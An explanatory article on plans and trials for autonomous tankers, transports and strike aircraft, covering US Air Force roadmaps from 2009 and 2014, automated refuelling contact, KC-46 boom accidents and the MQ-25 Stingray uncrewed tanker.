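# Autonomous aircraft for air refuelling, airlift and strategic strike

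## What planners want autonomous aircraft to do

Autonomous aircraft for air refuelling, airlift and strategic strike are large aircraft that would fly these missions with nobody aboard and make some of the decisions that crews make now. Most are still proposals. In air refuelling, a tanker passes fuel to another aircraft in flight. Airlift means moving people and cargo by air. Strategic strike means a long-range attack, conventional or nuclear, on targets that matter to the outcome of a whole war. Crews aboard the aircraft do nearly all of this work today, and planners have been asking for most of the past two decades which of these aircraft could fly without them.

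One of the oldest and most ambitious plans is the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which looks ahead to the service's centenary in 2047. The civilian and military heads of the air force signed it in May 2009. They wanted uncrewed aircraft, which have no pilot aboard and are either flown remotely or fly themselves, to become "viable alternatives" to crewed ones across a range of missions. The plan was a vision rather than a list of aircraft to buy. The planners assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time and that their milestones would fit the budget. They also stated that they had not done a capabilities-based assessment, the formal study in which the Pentagon works out what it needs before it buys anything.

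### One airframe for the heavy work

The planners sorted future uncrewed aircraft by size, with a special category for hypersonic, very stealthy and very long-endurance designs. Small aircraft ranged from hand-launched craft down to ones small enough to fly indoors, medium aircraft were "fighter sized", and large ones were "tanker sized". The medium and large types would each have a common core airframe with interchangeable payloads, so a ground crew could swap a radar for a cargo pallet or a fuel tank without the need for a new aircraft design.

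The large type, the MQ-L, would develop in three stages. The MQ-La would be a surveillance aircraft, with radar to follow vehicles on the ground and equipment to intercept signals, and it might in time replace crewed radar and command aircraft such as the AWACS. The MQ-Lb would have a bay for sensors, jammers, pallets or fuel tanks. Crewed and uncrewed transports would fly in formation, then split up and land wherever each load was needed. The MQ-Lc would handle surveillance, airlift, air refuelling, strategic attack, global strike (attack over intercontinental distances), support for troops under fire and disaster relief.

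Mathewson, the colonel responsible for carrying out the plan, gave a more detailed sequence for refuelling in *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a set of briefing slides from July 2009. The MQ-La would only receive fuel, the MQ-Lb would also supply fuel and carry cargo, and the MQ-Lc would add strategic attack. He also showed a concept study in which a transport, a tanker and a long-range strike aircraft shared components, a similar shape and a production line, which would bring three expensive development programmes closer to one.

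This went far beyond what the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft could do in 2009. The only large one was the Global Hawk, a reconnaissance aircraft with a maximum payload of 3,000 pounds. By comparison, the KC-135, the main American tanker, can carry roughly 200,000 pounds of fuel for other aircraft.

The planners proposed a sensible order for introducing autonomy, starting with predictable flights such as large cargo deliveries. These follow a known route between known airfields, with no other aircraft a few metres away and, ideally, no enemy fire. Cooperation between several aircraft would follow. Around 2030, a version of the medium type, the MQ-M, would serve as a small tanker. The last stage, from 2025 to 2047, would bring full autonomy, including automatic air refuelling, aircraft that repair themselves in flight, and automatic engagement of targets. The planners made this stage depend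 on legal and policy decisions. Even at this stage, they wanted people to be able to raise or lower the level of autonomy during a mission.

Some of these dates have passed. The Air Force wanted the first medium and large types by 2020 and got neither. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) reported that a successor to the Reaper, the armed drone then replacing the Predator, was also expected by 2020. In September 2026 the service was still developing one, and it hopes to deploy the first hundred by 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The other two targets are not yet overdue. The small tanker is due by 2030, and the window for full autonomy opened last year and runs for two more decades.

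### What the Air Force kept in 2014

The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which covers the period to 2038, replaced the plan in February 2014, less than five years after it was issued. The service now called the aircraft remotely piloted aircraft (RPA), and its new definition required a qualified pilot at a ground station. Money was also tighter. The 2009 planners had assumed that they could afford their milestones, but by 2014 planners assumed only that the service could soften the effect of sequestration, the automatic cuts then being made to the federal budget.

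The RPA Vector kept much of the earlier vision, including payloads that plug into a common bay, mixed formations of crewed and uncrewed transports, and pallets that load themselves while people watch. It barely kept the single airframe for all heavy missions. The planners now wrote that the next large type would "potentially" have one common core airframe, and a paragraph later they dropped the expectation that any one aircraft would be capable of every mission. They also moved the next medium type to the "2030 timeframe".

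Separate concepts with their own names replaced the MQ-Lc. The CQ-X covered several cargo aircraft. A small version would take off vertically and belong to a brigade or battalion. A larger one would carry three to five pallets around a theatre of war and have its own machinery for loading and unloading. Another might fly heavy loads from the United States to the theatre. For a quicker start, the planners suggested converting existing transports so that they could fly with or without a crew. The KCQ-AR, a tanker, would find its receivers (the aircraft that take its fuel), fly the refuelling track and manage the approach and contact automatically. It would also have to meet every requirement for a crewed tanker except those that exist for the crew's sake.

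Strike's role in the plans shrank the most between 2009 and 2014. In 2009 planners listed strategic attack and global strike as the last and most ambitious jobs for large uncrewed aircraft. In 2014 they gave strategic attack one sentence, in which remotely piloted aircraft would join other long-range weapons in hitting targets such as enemy leaders and ballistic missiles, though elsewhere they mentioned possible uncrewed versions of long-range strike aircraft. In both documents they left nuclear strike to a separate policy debate.

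The requirements that the planners listed in 2014 explain the retreat from a universal airframe. A tanker has to match the speeds of every kind of receiver, from slow to fast. A theatre transport needs loading gear on board. A strike aircraft has to carry its weapons internally to stay stealthy, and the planners wanted it to fly both slowly at low level and at high supersonic speed. Modular payloads do little to reconcile these demands, which concern the aircraft's shape and engines much more than the contents of its payload bay.

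An institutional change may have mattered more than the technical ones. The U.S. Air Force let the command in charge of each mission decide whether an uncrewed aircraft made sense, and added that some missions suit crewed aircraft better. For tankers and transports, that was Air Mobility Command, so people who worked with crewed tankers would decide whether an uncrewed one was the better choice.

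### Words that need pinning down

An optionally crewed aircraft can fly with or without a crew. A commander can choose whether to put a crew at risk, and can still use the aircraft if the remote controls fail or if politicians forbid an uncrewed flight. However, the aircraft has to carry a cockpit and life support as well as all the equipment for flying without a crew, which can reduce its range and stealth and make it more expensive.

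An automatic system carries out fixed steps, while an autonomous one chooses among actions to reach a goal set by people. The distinction is not always clear. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force classed an aircraft that steers itself around storms and traffic as automatic, because it would be following decision rules that programmers had written. Others would call the same behaviour autonomous, since nobody told the aircraft which way to turn.

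A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. The planners of 2009 expected a general shift from the first arrangement to the second as machines began to act faster than their supervisors could.

Contested airspace is airspace in which an enemy can threaten aircraft and disrupt their communications. The Predators and Reapers that inspired much of the enthusiasm for uncrewed aircraft had seldom flown in it. For this reason, the U.S. Air Force in 2014 called the usefulness of such aircraft across the whole range of military operations "mostly untested".

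None of these labels fits a whole aircraft well. For example, an uncrewed bomber might leave its base, take fuel from a crewed tanker over the ocean, attack a target and come home.

On the ground, the aircraft taxis automatically along a surveyed route and stops if something blocks the way. A person in the control tower watches, ready to stop it, so there is a human on the loop. In the air, it navigates autonomously. Its operators set a destination and arrival time, and it picks its own way around weather and traffic. It has far less freedom behind the tanker. Its computers constantly make small corrections to hold position, faster than a distant pilot could send them, but only to carry out one fixed task, and an operator aboard the tanker has to agree before the two aircraft connect. Over the target, it might have no discretion, only carrying the weapon to the release point and waiting for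 a person to approve the release.

The bomber's level of autonomy differs for taxi, navigation, refuelling contact and weapon release, and its owners could change any one of these levels without changing the others. In the Flight Plan, planners wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and in some cases by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people.

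Existing aircraft also show that an air force can remove the crew without handing over decisions to a machine, and vice versa. The U.S. Air Force recorded in 2009 that its pilots flew the Predator by hand, in a supervised semi-autonomous mode, or along a programmed route. Under manual control, the Predator had no crew aboard and very little autonomy. A modern fighter has a pilot aboard but is too unstable for human reflexes, so a computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces while the pilot gives directions.

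### Why take the crew out

The simplest reason to use an uncrewed aircraft is that it can go where commanders would hesitate to send people, including defended airspace and areas contaminated by chemical or radioactive material. For airlift, the 2014 planners imagined the CQ-X making urgent deliveries to threatened units in place of a crewed transport or a truck convoy. But they warned commanders against treating all uncrewed aircraft as expendable, because many are specialised and expensive. A tanker-sized aircraft would surely be among the expensive ones, and losing one, crewed or not, would endanger the aircraft waiting to refuel from it.

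Planners also want endurance, because crews get tired and rules limit how long they may fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared two aircraft in a hypothetical survey of refugees in the Darfur region of Sudan. In one flight, a U-2, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, could stay over the area for three hours and map about 3 percent of it. An uncrewed Global Hawk could stay for 20 hours and map 58 percent. Endurance alone cannot explain the whole gap, since the Global Hawk would map about nineteen times as much area in just under seven times as long.

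The 2014 planners expected that having no crew and plenty of fuel would greatly improve a tanker's range and time on station. The benefit is limited because a tanker burns fuel while it waits, which leaves less to give to other aircraft. Removing the crew helps most when the crew's working day would have ended before the fuel ran out.

Then there is the supply of people, where the argument has an odd twist. Uncrewed aircraft need a great many of them. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force was about 100 pilots short for its larger uncrewed aircraft, and it expected the work to occupy nearly 15,000 people in all, of whom only about 1,650 would be pilots. Maintainers and intelligence staff made up most of the rest. The savings were supposed to come from having each pilot look after several aircraft. Mathewson borrowed an analogy from container ports, where automation had taken one harbour from four operators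 per crane to one operator for six cranes, and then did the sum for a fleet of Reapers:

| Arrangement for 50 continuous Reaper patrols | Pilots |
|---|---|
| 10 pilots per patrol, plus 70 to fly aircraft to and from their stations | 570 |
| Each pilot can fly up to four aircraft, 5 pilots per patrol | 250 |
| The same for half the patrols, the other half automated with 25 people monitoring | 150 |

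The slide gives the saving in the last case as 64 percent, but its figures work out to 74 percent. The more serious difficulty is that such savings may not apply to every mission. In 2014 the U.S. Air Force wrote that, in the near term, one crew could control several aircraft only if the aircraft were highly autonomous, the airspace was free of serious threats, and no lethal force was used. Routine cargo flights and tankers well behind the front might meet these conditions, but a bomber on its way to a defended target does not meet the last two.

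The last big reason is distance. By 2014 American strategy had turned towards the Asia-Pacific region. According to a Pentagon document that the planners quoted, distance is arguably the greatest single obstacle to getting forces into a fight. The planners also listed a mission range of 1,000 nautical miles among the requirements for uncrewed attack aircraft. Guam, the westernmost American territory and the site of a major air base, is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan. At such distances, what other aircraft can do depends on tankers, and long flights wear crews out. Removing the crew does little directly for a large aircraft's range, since a few people and their seats weigh very little compared with its fuel. But it allows longer missions and makes commanders more willing to send the aircraft forward.

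It was unclear whether airmen would accept uncrewed aircraft in these roles. Air & Space Forces Magazine predicted in 2009 that surveillance would cause little controversy but that uncrewed tankers and airlifters would provoke more debate. It described cadets who were excited about flying the newest fighters but merely resigned to drones, and it judged culture to be perhaps the hardest problem, one that no roadmap could fix. The planners also wanted to keep crewed aircraft able to threaten strategic targets in case an enemy cut the datalinks.

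### The thousand aircraft of 2032

In September 2026 the Air Force set a target of 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032, along with tens of thousands of cheap long-range munitions, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft*. How much the target matters for tankers, transports and bombers depends on which types of aircraft make up the 1,000.

Half of them are collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fight alongside crewed fighters and under their direction. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, told a conference on 14 September that the service intends to have at least 500 by 2032, doing "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today", DefenseScoop reported. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In USAF's Plans*, described 500 as an increase over the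 service's recent plans. General Atomics and Anduril are building the first models. The Air Force had aimed for a price of about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35, and officials say the programme is coming in below that.

The other half are Massed Modular Aircraft, the long-delayed successors to the Reaper, with 100 due by 2029 and 500 by 2032. Meink counted the munitions separately. They are inexpensive cruise missiles, and the Air Force wants to buy nearly 28,000 of them over five years.

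That accounts for the full thousand, and none of them is a tanker, transport or bomber. All correspond to the class that planners in 2009 called medium. A purchase target does not cover everything a service is experimenting with, and engineers have made real progress on parts of the heavier missions, especially the few minutes when a tanker and a receiver must fly in close formation. But the Air Force has promised a date only for the aircraft that replace or accompany fighters and Reapers, not for the tanker-sized class.

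## Automating the contact between tanker and receiver

Air forces refuel aircraft in flight by two methods. One uses a boom, a rigid telescopic pipe under the tanker's tail with small fins that let an operator on the tanker steer it into a socket on the receiver. In the other, called probe-and-drogue, the tanker trails a hose with a basket (the drogue) on its end, and the receiver's pilot pushes a pipe (the probe) into the basket. The U.S. Air Force prefers the boom and keeps drogues mainly for helicopters and V-22 tiltrotors. The U.S. Navy, the Marine Corps and many other countries mostly use drogues, according to The War Zone's *Work Toward KC-135 Tankers That Fly Themselves, Uncrewed Cargo Aircraft Pressing Ahead*.

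With a boom, the receiver's pilot tries to hold still while an operator on the tanker aims the boom. With a drogue, the tanker crew can't do the aiming, so the receiver's pilot has to steer a probe into the drogue, a basket that moves with every gust. An automatic boom could therefore serve any receiver able to hold its position, whereas drogue refuelling has to be automated in every type of receiver.

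### A refuelling from start to finish

A refuelling begins with the rendezvous. The two crews agree on a place, a height and a time, the tanker flies a racetrack pattern there, and the receiver usually joins from behind and below. Most of this is ordinary navigation, but the last mile or two is harder because the receiver has to lose its extra speed before it arrives. Most uncrewed aircraft fly between fixed waypoints, whereas joining a tanker means flying to a point that moves and turns.

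The receiver then matches the tanker's speed at the pre-contact position, a short way behind the boom or basket. Its pilot judges distance by eye from the tanker's shape, markings and lights, which is harder at night or in cloud. Air off the tanker's wings and engines pushes the receiver down and rocks it. The push varies from place to place, so a correction that works in one spot is wrong a few feet away. A large receiver also disturbs the tanker.

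In the next stage, closure, a pilot refuelling from a boom eases forward into the volume of air that the boom can reach and stays there, while a pilot refuelling from a drogue has to fly the probe into the basket. The receiver's nose pushes a bow wave of air ahead of it, which shoves the light basket aside just before the probe arrives. In the first American trials of automatic drogue refuelling, the basket began to move when it was about 8 feet from the probe. The aircraft was closing at 1.5 feet per second, so it had about five seconds to respond.

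In boom refuelling, the operator extends the boom's telescopic section into the receiver's socket, where latches grip the nozzle. In drogue refuelling, the receiver's probe must enter near the middle of the basket, fast enough to latch but not so fast that the hose goes slack and whips. Dibley, Allen and Nabaa's *Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration Phase I Flight-Test Results* reports that pilots who misjudged this contact have dented skin panels, broken air-data sensors and probes, and cracked canopies.

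During fuel transfer, the receiver gets heavier and needs more power and a slightly different attitude to hold its position, while the tanker gets lighter. With a boom, the aircraft must also stay within the limits of how far it can extend and swing. With a hose, the receiver must push it partway back onto its reel before fuel can flow, then keep it within the range that allows flow.

When refuelling ends, the receiver backs away. If something goes wrong, either crew can call a breakaway, in which the aircraft disconnect at once, the receiver slows and drops back, and the tanker pulls ahead. Equipment on the tanker can also disconnect automatically when the boom nears the end of its travel.

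An emergency separation, or breakaway, can itself cause damage, as it did when a KC-46 was refuelling an F-22 over the Atlantic on 8 July 2025. The KC-46, the U.S. Air Force's newest tanker, has a boom that is known to be too stiff, so a receiver's pilot has to add power to push it in, then reduce power before the aircraft drifts too far forward. The boom operator was an instructor with more than 1,000 flight hours, and the F-22 pilot was a student with 13 hours in the type. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boom Operator and F-22 Pilot Errors Combined in $10 Million KC-46 Mishap*, the operator called two breakaways before the aircraft first connected, and then gave four spoken corrections in under 15 seconds.

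The F-22 kept creeping forward. The operator's steering put a sideways load on the nozzle, which jammed in the socket, and an attempt to disconnect failed. The operator ordered a breakaway without pulling the boom back. When the nozzle tore free, the boom sprang up into the tanker's tail, snapped and fell into the sea. Investigators mainly blamed the operator's control inputs and thought the nozzle would probably have come loose if the operator had waited.

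It was the fourth such jam in a few years. Task & Purpose's *Air Force faults crew in second tanker accident that tore off boom* put the damage from the previous three, two in 2022 and one in 2024, at $22 million. Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Air Force Investigations Reveal KC-46 "Stiff Boom" Nozzle-Binding Risk* reported that investigators of the 2024 accident again cited the operator's inputs and the receiver, an F-15E, which was closing too fast and did not stabilize.

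These accidents make a fair case for automation. A computer can return the boom's controls to neutral every time, as the manual instructs, whereas an operator under pressure may forget. But the accidents also show that a simple safety rule, such as "disconnect when the boom is nearly fully compressed", works only if the nozzle can release. An automatic system would therefore also need to measure the load on the nozzle and keep it low from the start.

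### Finding the other aircraft

Ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres, which is too much error for hitting a refuelling basket. But two aircraft flying close together receive the same satellite signals through the same part of the atmosphere, so they share most of their errors. If the tanker sends its measurements to the receiver by radio, a computer can subtract one position from the other, which removes most of the shared error. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, fill the gaps between satellite readings. They respond quickly but drift over time, and the satellite readings correct the drift.

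Automating the contact takes little equipment. In the trials described by Dibley and colleagues, engineers added two antennas and a pallet of computers to the tanker but did not change its refuelling gear. The error in relative position had a standard deviation of 0.35 feet vertically and 0.3 feet sideways, or about 10 centimetres in each direction.

A drogue moves around behind the tanker and has no satellite receiver, so a camera on the receiving aircraft has to find it and measure its direction and distance. For an automatic boom, cameras on the tanker locate the fuel socket on the receiving aircraft. Cameras do not need satellite signals, which an enemy can jam, but glare, darkness and cloud can prevent them from detecting the drogue or socket.

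Software can combine measurements from two sensors by giving more weight to the more accurate one. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations a and b, the best weighted average has a variance of 1/(1/a² + 1/b²). A satellite system with an error of 10 centimetres and a camera with an error of 5 centimetres would have a combined error of about 4.5 centimetres, only slightly better than the camera alone. The stronger reason to carry both is that comparing their measurements can reveal a fault in either one, such as the camera locking onto the wrong object.

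The position estimate feeds a control loop. Many times a second, a computer compares where the receiver is with where it should be, adjusts the controls and throttle slightly, and measures again. The loop's gain is how strongly it reacts to an error. An aircraft with too little gain trails behind a moving basket, while one with too much overshoots and begins to swing from side to side. The loop has to run aboard the aircraft because a distant pilot would react too late.

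Engineers set conditions for moving from one step to the next. In the American trials, the automatic system could take control only if the receiver was within 25 feet of its starting position in each direction and the radio link was working. The receiver then used satellite and inertial data to move to a point 20 feet behind the basket's expected position, and could go no further until the camera had found the basket. The camera guided it vertically and sideways during the final approach. After contact, the software gradually stopped using the camera, because the basket was attached to the probe and its position was no longer informative.

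The most important limit was the capture radius, which the engineers set at 0.775 feet, about 24 centimetres, around the centre of the basket. If the probe was outside that circle in the last part of the approach, the system declared a miss, froze its vertical and sideways commands and backed straight out. The engineers deliberately made this test strict because wrongly declaring a capture would send the aircraft blindly forward into a loose basket, while wrongly declaring a miss would only mean another attempt and a delay of a minute or so.

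### The odds of hitting the basket

A simple model shows how accurate the guidance has to be. Suppose that the probe's horizontal and vertical errors are independent, follow the usual bell curve, and have the same standard deviation s. The chance that the probe arrives at a distance r from the centre is then proportional to r × exp(−r²/2s²). Adding up these chances from the centre out to the capture radius R gives

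P(capture) = 1 − exp(−R²/2s²)

For a capture radius of 20 centimetres, the chance of capture is about 86 percent if the error s is 10 centimetres and 99.97 percent if it is 5 centimetres. Halving the error cuts misses from about one in seven attempts to about one in 3,000.

These figures are illustrative, and the second is far too good to be true. The formula assumes that the guidance is aimed, on average, at the centre of the basket. If the bow wave has just pushed the basket aside and the aircraft has not caught up, there is a steady offset as well as the random error:

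| Random error (s) | No offset | 10 cm offset | 20 cm offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 86% | 73% | 40% |
| 5 cm | 99.97% | 97% | 45% |

*Illustrative chances of capture for a radius of 20 cm.*

With a 20-centimetre offset, halving the random error barely helps. The model also leaves out the speed and angle of the probe, whether the latch closes, camera failures, and gusts that produce large errors more often than a bell curve predicts. In an accurate system, nearly all the misses would come from factors like these.

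The American trials in 2006 suggest how much this matters. With the trials' measured navigation errors and capture radius, the formula gives about a 94 percent chance of catching a basket that hangs still in a known place, but the aircraft caught the real basket in only two of six attempts.

A low success rate per attempt can be acceptable because the receiver can try again. If each attempt has an 86 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, a receiver would connect within two attempts 98 percent of the time. A receiver short of fuel may not have time for many more, but being able to miss without breaking anything matters most.

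### From two in six to eighteen in eighteen

NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, ran the trials jointly. An F/A-18 fighter stood in for an uncrewed aircraft. Its pilot took off, flew to the tanker and handed over control. The tanker was a converted Boeing 707 with a drogue. DARPA's project manager chose the drogue because it was the harder test for an autonomous system, and said the results would apply to booms too, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time.

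The engineers tested in stages, flying first behind a business jet that was cheaper to hire than the tanker. Hydraulic faults and radio interference then cut short three flights behind the tanker. The system did not try for the basket until the last flight, on 30 August 2006, when it made two captures and declared four misses. One of the misses was a false alarm, because the basket centred itself on the probe while the aircraft was still slowing to retreat.

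Dibley and colleagues traced the failures to control movements that were too gentle. Almost all were so small that a standard F/A-18 would have ignored them if a pilot had made them with the stick. The aircraft flew very smoothly but could not keep up with the basket once the bow wave moved it, by as much as 1.8 feet upward in the first attempt. The remedy was to raise the gain, and the pilots' larger movements suggested that it could be raised considerably. The aircraft did back away safely after every miss.

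The two captures revealed a different problem. After connecting, the fighter moved forward to the refuelling position but sat 5.5 to 8.5 feet too low, which bent the hose where it met the basket. Human pilots avoid this without much thought by climbing a little as the hose winds in, which keeps its natural curve. The software could have held a higher position, but the engineers had left that setting at zero to keep the test simple. Automation has to copy small habits like this one, which people may not have written down as requirements.

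Ten more flights followed, ending in 2007. DefenceTalk reported that the best of several control methods connected in all 18 attempts, in turbulence that moved the basket by up to five feet from peak to peak. That much movement was near the limit for routine refuelling by human pilots. The system could also join the tanker from two nautical miles behind and 1,000 feet below, and make contact in a turn, which pilots usually avoid.

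Most of the improvement came from better video processing, which stopped the camera from losing the basket, and new control software, which anticipated much of the basket's movement. In one approach, the aircraft followed the basket through a full three-foot swing in the last two seconds and stayed within four inches of its centre. Instructors tell human pilots not to chase the basket like this, because people react too late and make the swing worse.

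Dick Ewers, the NASA test pilot aboard, compared early versions of the software to "flying like a second lieutenant" but judged the final one "better than a skilled pilot". He thought good pilots could sometimes rescue an approach at the last second, but risked tearing off the basket or breaking the probe when they tried. But all 18 attempts took place in level flight with a pilot aboard in case of trouble, and 18 successes are too few to give a good estimate of how often a rare, dangerous failure would occur.

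### Uncrewed receivers and automatic booms

Eight years later, in April 2015, the X-47B became the first aircraft with nobody aboard to take fuel in flight. The experimental jet, which Northrop Grumman built for the U.S. Navy, moved in behind a 707 tanker, connected to its drogue, refuelled and flew home. It combined satellite navigation with infrared imaging, partly in case satellite signals were lost. Engineers had been developing the refuelling system since 2012 on a crewed Learjet, according to Space War's *X-47B unmanned aerial system demos in-flight refueling* (2015).

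Northrop's programme manager said that automatic refuelling had reached a "tipping point" and was feasible, but acknowledged that more test flights would help. The flight showed that the method could work on an aircraft very different from the F/A-18. But it was a demonstration behind a cooperative tanker, and the Navy turned next to an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25, instead of an uncrewed receiver.

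Automatic booms have come closer to routine use. In 2020 Airbus made fully automatic boom contacts between one of its tankers and a Portuguese F-16. Cameras and image-processing software on the tanker find the receiver's socket, and a computer steers and extends the boom while the operator watches. The receiver needs no extra equipment. In July 2022, Spanish authorities certified the system for daylight use on the A330 MRTT, Airbus's main tanker. Certification is a much higher standard than a successful demonstration, but the daylight restriction excludes some of the conditions in which operators most need help.

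Airbus then worked on getting an uncrewed receiver into place. In its Auto'Mate trials, the tanker guided the drones. The first flight took off from Getafe in Spain on 21 March 2023, using an older A310 tanker as the testbed and DT-25 target drones as receivers (Airbus, 2023). FlightGlobal reported that the tanker brought a drone to a distance of 45 metres.

In a second campaign that November, Airbus used five drones, two of them computer simulations. The tanker controlled them together with the help of AI-based navigation, and they simulated a refuelling without passing any fuel. A distance of 45 metres is several times the 20 feet (about 6 metres) at which the American system began its final approach, so these trials concern rendezvous and formation flying more than contact. Their main contribution is the idea that a tanker could manage a queue of uncrewed receivers, which would be hard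 to coordinate by radio with one pilot per aircraft.

Boeing, which makes the KC-46, has also been demonstrating ways to automate the boom, The War Zone reported in 2024. General Jacqueline Van Ovost, then head of the command that manages American military transport, said she would add more autonomy to refuelling first, because automatic boom contacts were already starting to work. In July 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory invited proposals for boom automation that would allow uncrewed refuelling and reduce the need for an operator to monitor it, according to HigherGov (2025), a site that lists government contracts. The laboratory also asked for open interfaces to avoid depending on a single supplier.

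Automating the boom does not make the tanker itself autonomous. *Air Force contemplates unmanned tankers* (Williams, September 2026) reported that the technology to make very large aircraft autonomous was on its way but not yet available.

### What the KC-46's cameras show

On older American tankers, the boom operator looks at the receiver through a window in the tail. The KC-46's operator sits in the main cabin and sees the receiver on a 3D display fed by cameras under the tail. This vision system has been one of the aircraft's worst problems since it entered service in 2019.

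The system works in good conditions. Air & Space Forces Magazine watched a crew refuel F-16s in ideal daylight, which an instructor called "pretty by the book". The first contact still took a couple of attempts, and the operator pulled the boom back several feet to avoid scraping the fighter. Whenever the tanker passed directly between the sun and the receiver, a shadow fell across part of the picture and made distances harder to judge. *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that operators have had to rely on experience and workarounds in less favourable light.

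Boeing is developing a replacement, Remote Vision System 2.0. It has sharper colour cameras, larger screens, a rangefinder to measure the distance to the receiver, and a display with accurate viewing geometry, according to Shephard's *USAF braces for new KC-46 delay as RVS 2.0 troubles persist*. Accurate geometry matters because a slightly distorted view may lead the operator to steer the boom to the wrong place.

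The replacement has been delayed. Shephard reported an early plan to fit the first aircraft between April and June 2024, while Trevithick gives October 2025 as the original goal. In 2022, *KC-46 Tanker*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recommended that the Air Force check whether the technology was ready and test a prototype in realistic conditions, but the Air Force did not agree. Military Times (2025) reported that by May 2025 the expected date was summer 2027.

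The new vision system is now due in early 2028. Boeing (2026) announced in June that it had finished the first phase of flight tests. The Air Force plans to install the system when tankers come in for major maintenance, which would cut the time needed to convert the fleet from 13 years to seven, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision System Slips to 2028*. Some crews could therefore be using the old screens well into the 2030s. The Air Force also wants 75 more KC-46s, but Trevithick reports that it will not complete the deal until Boeing has finished the new vision system and fixed other faults.

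The KC-46's difficulties apply only partly to automatic booms. A computer can take the measurements it needs directly from several cameras and a rangefinder, so it doesn't need a comfortable picture with convincing depth. Airbus's certified system suggests that this can work, at least by day. But if glare hides the socket from the camera, software can't see it any better than the operator can. An air force that automates the boom to avoid a poor display may also still have to fix the display, as long as a person has to supervise the boom and see problems in time to stop it.

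Under the Air Force's latest request for AI, people would still do the steering. In October 2026 it asked small companies for software that would analyse video from the tankers' cameras and give crews a "hot wash", a quick review straight after a refuelling, according to *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling* (Peck, 2026). *US Air Force turns to AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the software would use computer vision and heat maps to assess KC-46 training with less human bias.

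Investigators learn a lot from the rare flight that tears off a boom, but much less from the many in which an operator pushes too hard without causing an accident. AI software that measured every approach in the same way could find those near misses and show which habits precede them. Engineers could also test an automatic boom against the software's measurements of how good operators work in glare, shadow and turbulence. However, the software would miss any problem the cameras failed to capture.

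## Flying a tanker without a crew

The uncrewed tanker closest to service is the MQ-25A Stingray, a jet Boeing is building for the U.S. Navy's aircraft carriers. It trails a hose and drogue from a pod under its wing. With this system, the receiver's pilot does the delicate flying during contact while the tanker mostly holds a steady course, so a small drogue tanker is the easiest kind to fly without a crew. A large tanker with a boom is much harder, and the U.S. Air Force has not yet decided what its next one should be.

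### A tanker that flies its own route

Carriers currently have no dedicated tankers. Instead, they fit refuelling pods and extra fuel tanks to some of their F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters, which cannot attack while on tanker duty. According to the U.S. Navy's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026), the MQ-25 will take over this work, freeing the fighters and letting them fly farther.

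The MQ-25A's operators, whom the Navy calls air vehicle pilots, plan a route, set its waypoints and give the command to start, according to Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026). Computers on the aircraft then manage the engine, navigation and flight controls. The operators act as a "human on the loop", monitoring the aircraft's health and performance from a control station and changing or aborting the mission if needed.

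On its first flight, the aircraft taxied, took off, flew and landed after its operators pressed a few buttons. Boeing calls this autonomous, but by the stricter distinction much of it was automatic, because the aircraft followed a plan that people had set beforehand.

Tanker crews also make decisions that have little to do with flying, such as which of two fighters short of fuel goes first, or how long to wait for a third that is late. A KC-135's crew can settle this by talking to the other pilots, while the MQ-25's operators will have to do it from the ship through a data link.

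The Navy tested part of that link in October 2026. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) reported that operators aboard USS Ronald Reagan, under way in the Pacific, used a network of low-orbit satellites to connect to and control an MQ-25 at Boeing's site in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away. The test was meant to check procedures, networks and interfaces, so it provides little evidence about controlling a tanker in flight while an enemy jams the signals.

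### From the prototype to the first Navy aircraft

Boeing's prototype, T1, first flew in 2019 and flew about 125 hours in total. On 4 June 2021 it passed fuel to a Super Hornet, the first time an uncrewed aircraft had refuelled another aircraft. By mid-September it had also refuelled an E-2D, a propeller-driven radar aircraft, and an F-35C stealth fighter. These receivers differ greatly in speed and shape, so the transfers were a useful check that pilots could hold position in T1's wake. But in these tests T1 flew from an ordinary runway, and every receiver had a pilot.

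The prototype has also helped sailors prepare to handle an uncrewed aircraft on a ship. D'Urso (2026) reported in *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz* that the prototype was aboard the Nimitz during an Atlantic exercise in June.

The first aircraft built for the Navy took off from Mascoutah, Illinois, on 25 April 2026 and flew for about two hours while its operators checked its basic controls, engine and handling. Heckert (2026), in *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight*, announced the next flight on 10 July. On that flight, the aircraft raised and lowered its landing gear and carried new software that will support later tests over a wider range of flying conditions.

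The programme is years late. When the Navy chose Boeing in 2018, it hoped to have the aircraft in service by 2024. In 2025 its leaders promised a first flight that year, but the aircraft did not fly until 2026. The Navy has nevertheless moved quickly towards production, announcing approval in May 2026, less than a month after the first flight and well before Boeing announced the second.

In September, the Navy ordered three production aircraft for $562 million (D'Urso, 2026, *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray*). It had already ordered 11 for testing. The new aircraft cost about $187 million each, although early orders often include one-off costs. Ordering this early saves time if the design is sound, but if carrier trials reveal a serious fault, Boeing will have to fix aircraft that are already on the production line.

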